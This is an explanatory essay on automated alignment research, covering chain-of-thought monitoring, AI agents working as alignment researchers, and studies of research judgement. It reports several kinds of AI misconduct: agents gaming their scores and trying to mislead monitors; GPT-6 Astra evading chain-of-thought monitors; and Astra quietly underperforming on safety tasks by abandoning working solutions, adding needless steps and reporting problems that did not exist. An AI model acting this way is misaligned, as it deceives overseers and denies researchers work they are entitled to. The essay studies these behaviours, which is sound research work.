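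A verifier that rewards tidy solutions can teach a model to leave out false starts, doubts and abandoned plans, which a monitor would often want to see. The 2024 prover-verifier game did not directly penalize bad intentions, and nobody found that its maths solutions concealed any.

A separate written justification, like the translator's, could reconcile the two aims. Developers would train only the justification to be clear and leave the private reasoning for monitors to read. Kim and Lee's system already works this way, because the rewards for a clear translation never change the solver. o1-preview had a looser separation between its hidden reasoning and visible answer, although a single model wrote both.

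But the justification is not a reliable record of the reasoning. Kim and Lee told their translator to follow the solver's reasoning, but training checked only that the final answer matched. A translator could replace a strange or dishonest argument with a respectable one and still count as "faithful". That may be acceptable for a maths problem, where a valid proof is enough. But if an AI system recommends a new safety technique, people also need to know whether it had some other reason for preferring it.

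Even without direct training, chains of thought are becoming less informative. In July 2025 researchers from several organisations, including Pachocki, had recommended more work on monitoring them in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), while warning that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. By September 2026 Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and he gave three causes:

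- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, so it is harder to keep the reasoning separate.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at controlling it.
- Models can do much more without writing any reasoning down, so a monitor sees less of the work.

OpenAI's tests support the second point. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that Astra models could evade chain-of-thought monitors, though largely in tests that instructed them to. The next version was even better at evasion in some tests, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

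Pachocki hoped that researchers could slow the decline, perhaps by combining written reasoning with monitors that read a model's internal activity. But the third cause also weakens the case for a separate justification. If a model can reach an answer without writing out its reasoning, leaving its written reasoning untrained preserves a record that is less and less useful for monitoring.

### AI researchers with a score to improve

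The Superalignment team had studied critics and legibility partly so that people could one day supervise an automated alignment researcher. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments that used AI agents as alignment researchers. In both, the agents had a numerical score to improve, which avoided much of the difficulty of judging their work.

The first, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), used a problem from the Superalignment team's programme, how to train a strong model with a weak supervisor. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, and their best method recovered 97% of the gap. The work cost about $18,000,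 or $22 per agent-hour.

The best method worked less well outside the chat tasks it was developed on. It recovered 94% of the gap on maths but only 47% on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method helped with maths and made coding worse. The researchers found no statistically significant improvement when they tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. That test covered only one idea and scored it simply, but they also noted that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given.

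Some agents tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another, which was supposed to predict whether a program worked, ran the program to get the answer. The researchers disqualified these entries, which raised the score but showed nothing about how a weak supervisor can guide a stronger model.

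The second experiment shares an author, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, with the legibility project. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten known problems in small open models, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes on one chip.

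The score combined three to five tests of the same problem. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the training had closed. They took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so an agent could not succeed by solving one test and ignoring the others. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

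The agents improved the score on all ten problems. Their top methods also scored higher than the untrained model on a held-out test. Most of the improvement remained in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged. The researchers had to submit an idea without testing or revising it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities. This may reflect the difficulty of getting a method right without running it more than the quality of the ideas.

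The researchers also started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups reached similar scores. But all of the agents could read a survey of earlier human research, so this shows only that an expert's suggestion helped them little beyond what the published literature already offered.

Both of the 2024 ideas, legibility and AI critics, reappear in the rules of this experiment. People could not rerun every method, so each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results, and could not change the explanation afterwards. Two AI monitors acted as critics. One read the code for rule violations. The other compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed materially or if the paper omitted something a reader would need to reproduce it.

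A later search of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, agents built training data to resemble the tests or tried to mislead the monitor. One agent planned to defend data modelled on a forbidden test by calling it a "generic pressure pattern". The researchers did not report any method from these attempts as a success. But 2.4% is only the share that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues noted that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

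They also ran a small version of what Leike had proposed in 2023, in which one AI system helps to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best result, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise scores on the same type of test.

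### Choosing research without a score

Anthropic concluded from the April experiment that agents may not need a good sense of which ideas are promising if they can test enough of them. The main bottleneck in alignment research would then be evaluating results rather than coming up with ideas. But much of alignment research has no score like the ones in these experiments, so someone has to choose between ideas before anyone knows how they will turn out.

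In *TASTE* (2026), Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton tested whether AI can make such choices. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated them. Each researcher first worked alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their ratings. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher's choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts.

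Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, and guessing could explain every score except Fable 5's. Models also changed their preferences when the researchers reversed the order of the two proposals. In the full paper, Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on pairs of proposals written for the same question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

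The figure for people is less reassuring than it looks, because the 92 pairs were unusually clear cases. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68%, but only for judgements the researcher was highly confident in. Researchers were compared with people from a different discussion pair, so the improvement was not simply due to two people persuading each other. Some disagreements had arisen because one person misread a proposal, which discussion could fix, while others were about whether a technique would work.

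Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so a model that disagrees with the experts could sometimes be right, and TASTE can't show when. For this reason, Leike had refused in 2023 to use expert verdicts as the standard.

A second study, *rTaste* (2026), suggests something similar without relying on the same experts. AI agents read a new research paper, proposed follow-up experiments, predicted the results and chose among their own proposals. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote most of the proposals that counted as both non-obvious and going beyond the original paper. The agents' predictions were better than a simple base rate, but there was no evidence that the experiment an agent chose was better than the one it had written first.

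Together these studies suggest that in research, AI systems have become better at producing plausible ideas than at choosing between them. Suppose 128 proposals enter a knockout tournament in which a judge picks the better proposal in each pair. The best proposal has to survive seven rounds, so if the judge is right 60% of the time, that proposal's chance of winning is 0.6⁷, or about 3%. The chance rises to about 16% if the judge is right 77% of the time, and falls to just under 1% if a coin flip decides each pair. Real accuracy would vary from pair to pair, but even at the human rate, a judge would probably discard the best idea. An experiment with a reliable score avoids this problem because it can test all 128.

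This is compatible with Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation. He was thinking partly of finished work, whereas choosing a proposal means predicting the result of research nobody has done. The Codex results show that models can check finished code with far fewer resources than it takes to write. But Leike's plan also required people to decide whether a suggested direction was good without waiting years for the outcome, and TASTE tests a very similar judgement. The experts in that study found it hard even when they could talk to a colleague.

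In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguished three ways automated safety research could fail. The AI might sabotage the research, or people and AI together might fail to find a solution and know that they had failed. The third, particularly dangerous possibility is that the results look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice, so developers wrongly believe the next system is safe. This could happen without any bad intent. Chen and colleagues cited this argument when they chose problems with established tests, and warned that their own results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

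### OpenAI's automated AI researcher

OpenAI still wants AI to help with alignment, but its stated goal has become broader. In 2023 Leike wanted to automate the parts of research specific to alignment and did not want his team to make AI better at research in general. Pachocki listed "building an automated AI researcher" as part of OpenAI's first priority, along with using it to work on alignment and keeping people involved as AI improves itself. The same system would also be able to speed up work on more capable models.

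He defended this by arguing that progress on alignment has usually depended on general progress in AI. RLHF was essential to the first AI assistants, for example, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with reasoning models. He also thought OpenAI could remain at the frontier only by researching how to automate AI development. The risk, which Aschenbrenner described in 2024, is that automation may speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment, because capabilities work has clearer measures of success. Pachocki acknowledged that progress in alignment might not keep ahead of progress in general intelligence. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he called for voluntary slowdowns, outside auditors and international coordination.

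OpenAI's researchers soon noticed that when they used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, it sometimes abandoned working solutions, added unnecessary steps or reported problems that did not exist. To investigate, they gave it matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria with the safety description and 16% with the other, according to the OpenAI report quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

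Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Safety research often involves trying to break a model's defences or training it to misbehave, and Astra may have treated such tasks as suspect without openly refusing them. This explanation fits the finding that the gap shrank substantially when the researchers excluded every case in which Astra's chain of thought contained even a slight ethical doubt.

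Even if the cause were harmless, the behaviour would be a serious problem for automated alignment research. In most of the sessions where researchers had noticed it, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it. Researchers discovered it because their projects were getting stuck. One project had stalled for days with Astra and moved quickly once they switched to another model. Such a comparison works when people know roughly how long a task should take and have a second model to try. Poor work would be much harder to notice on a research question that no person or other model had been able to answer.
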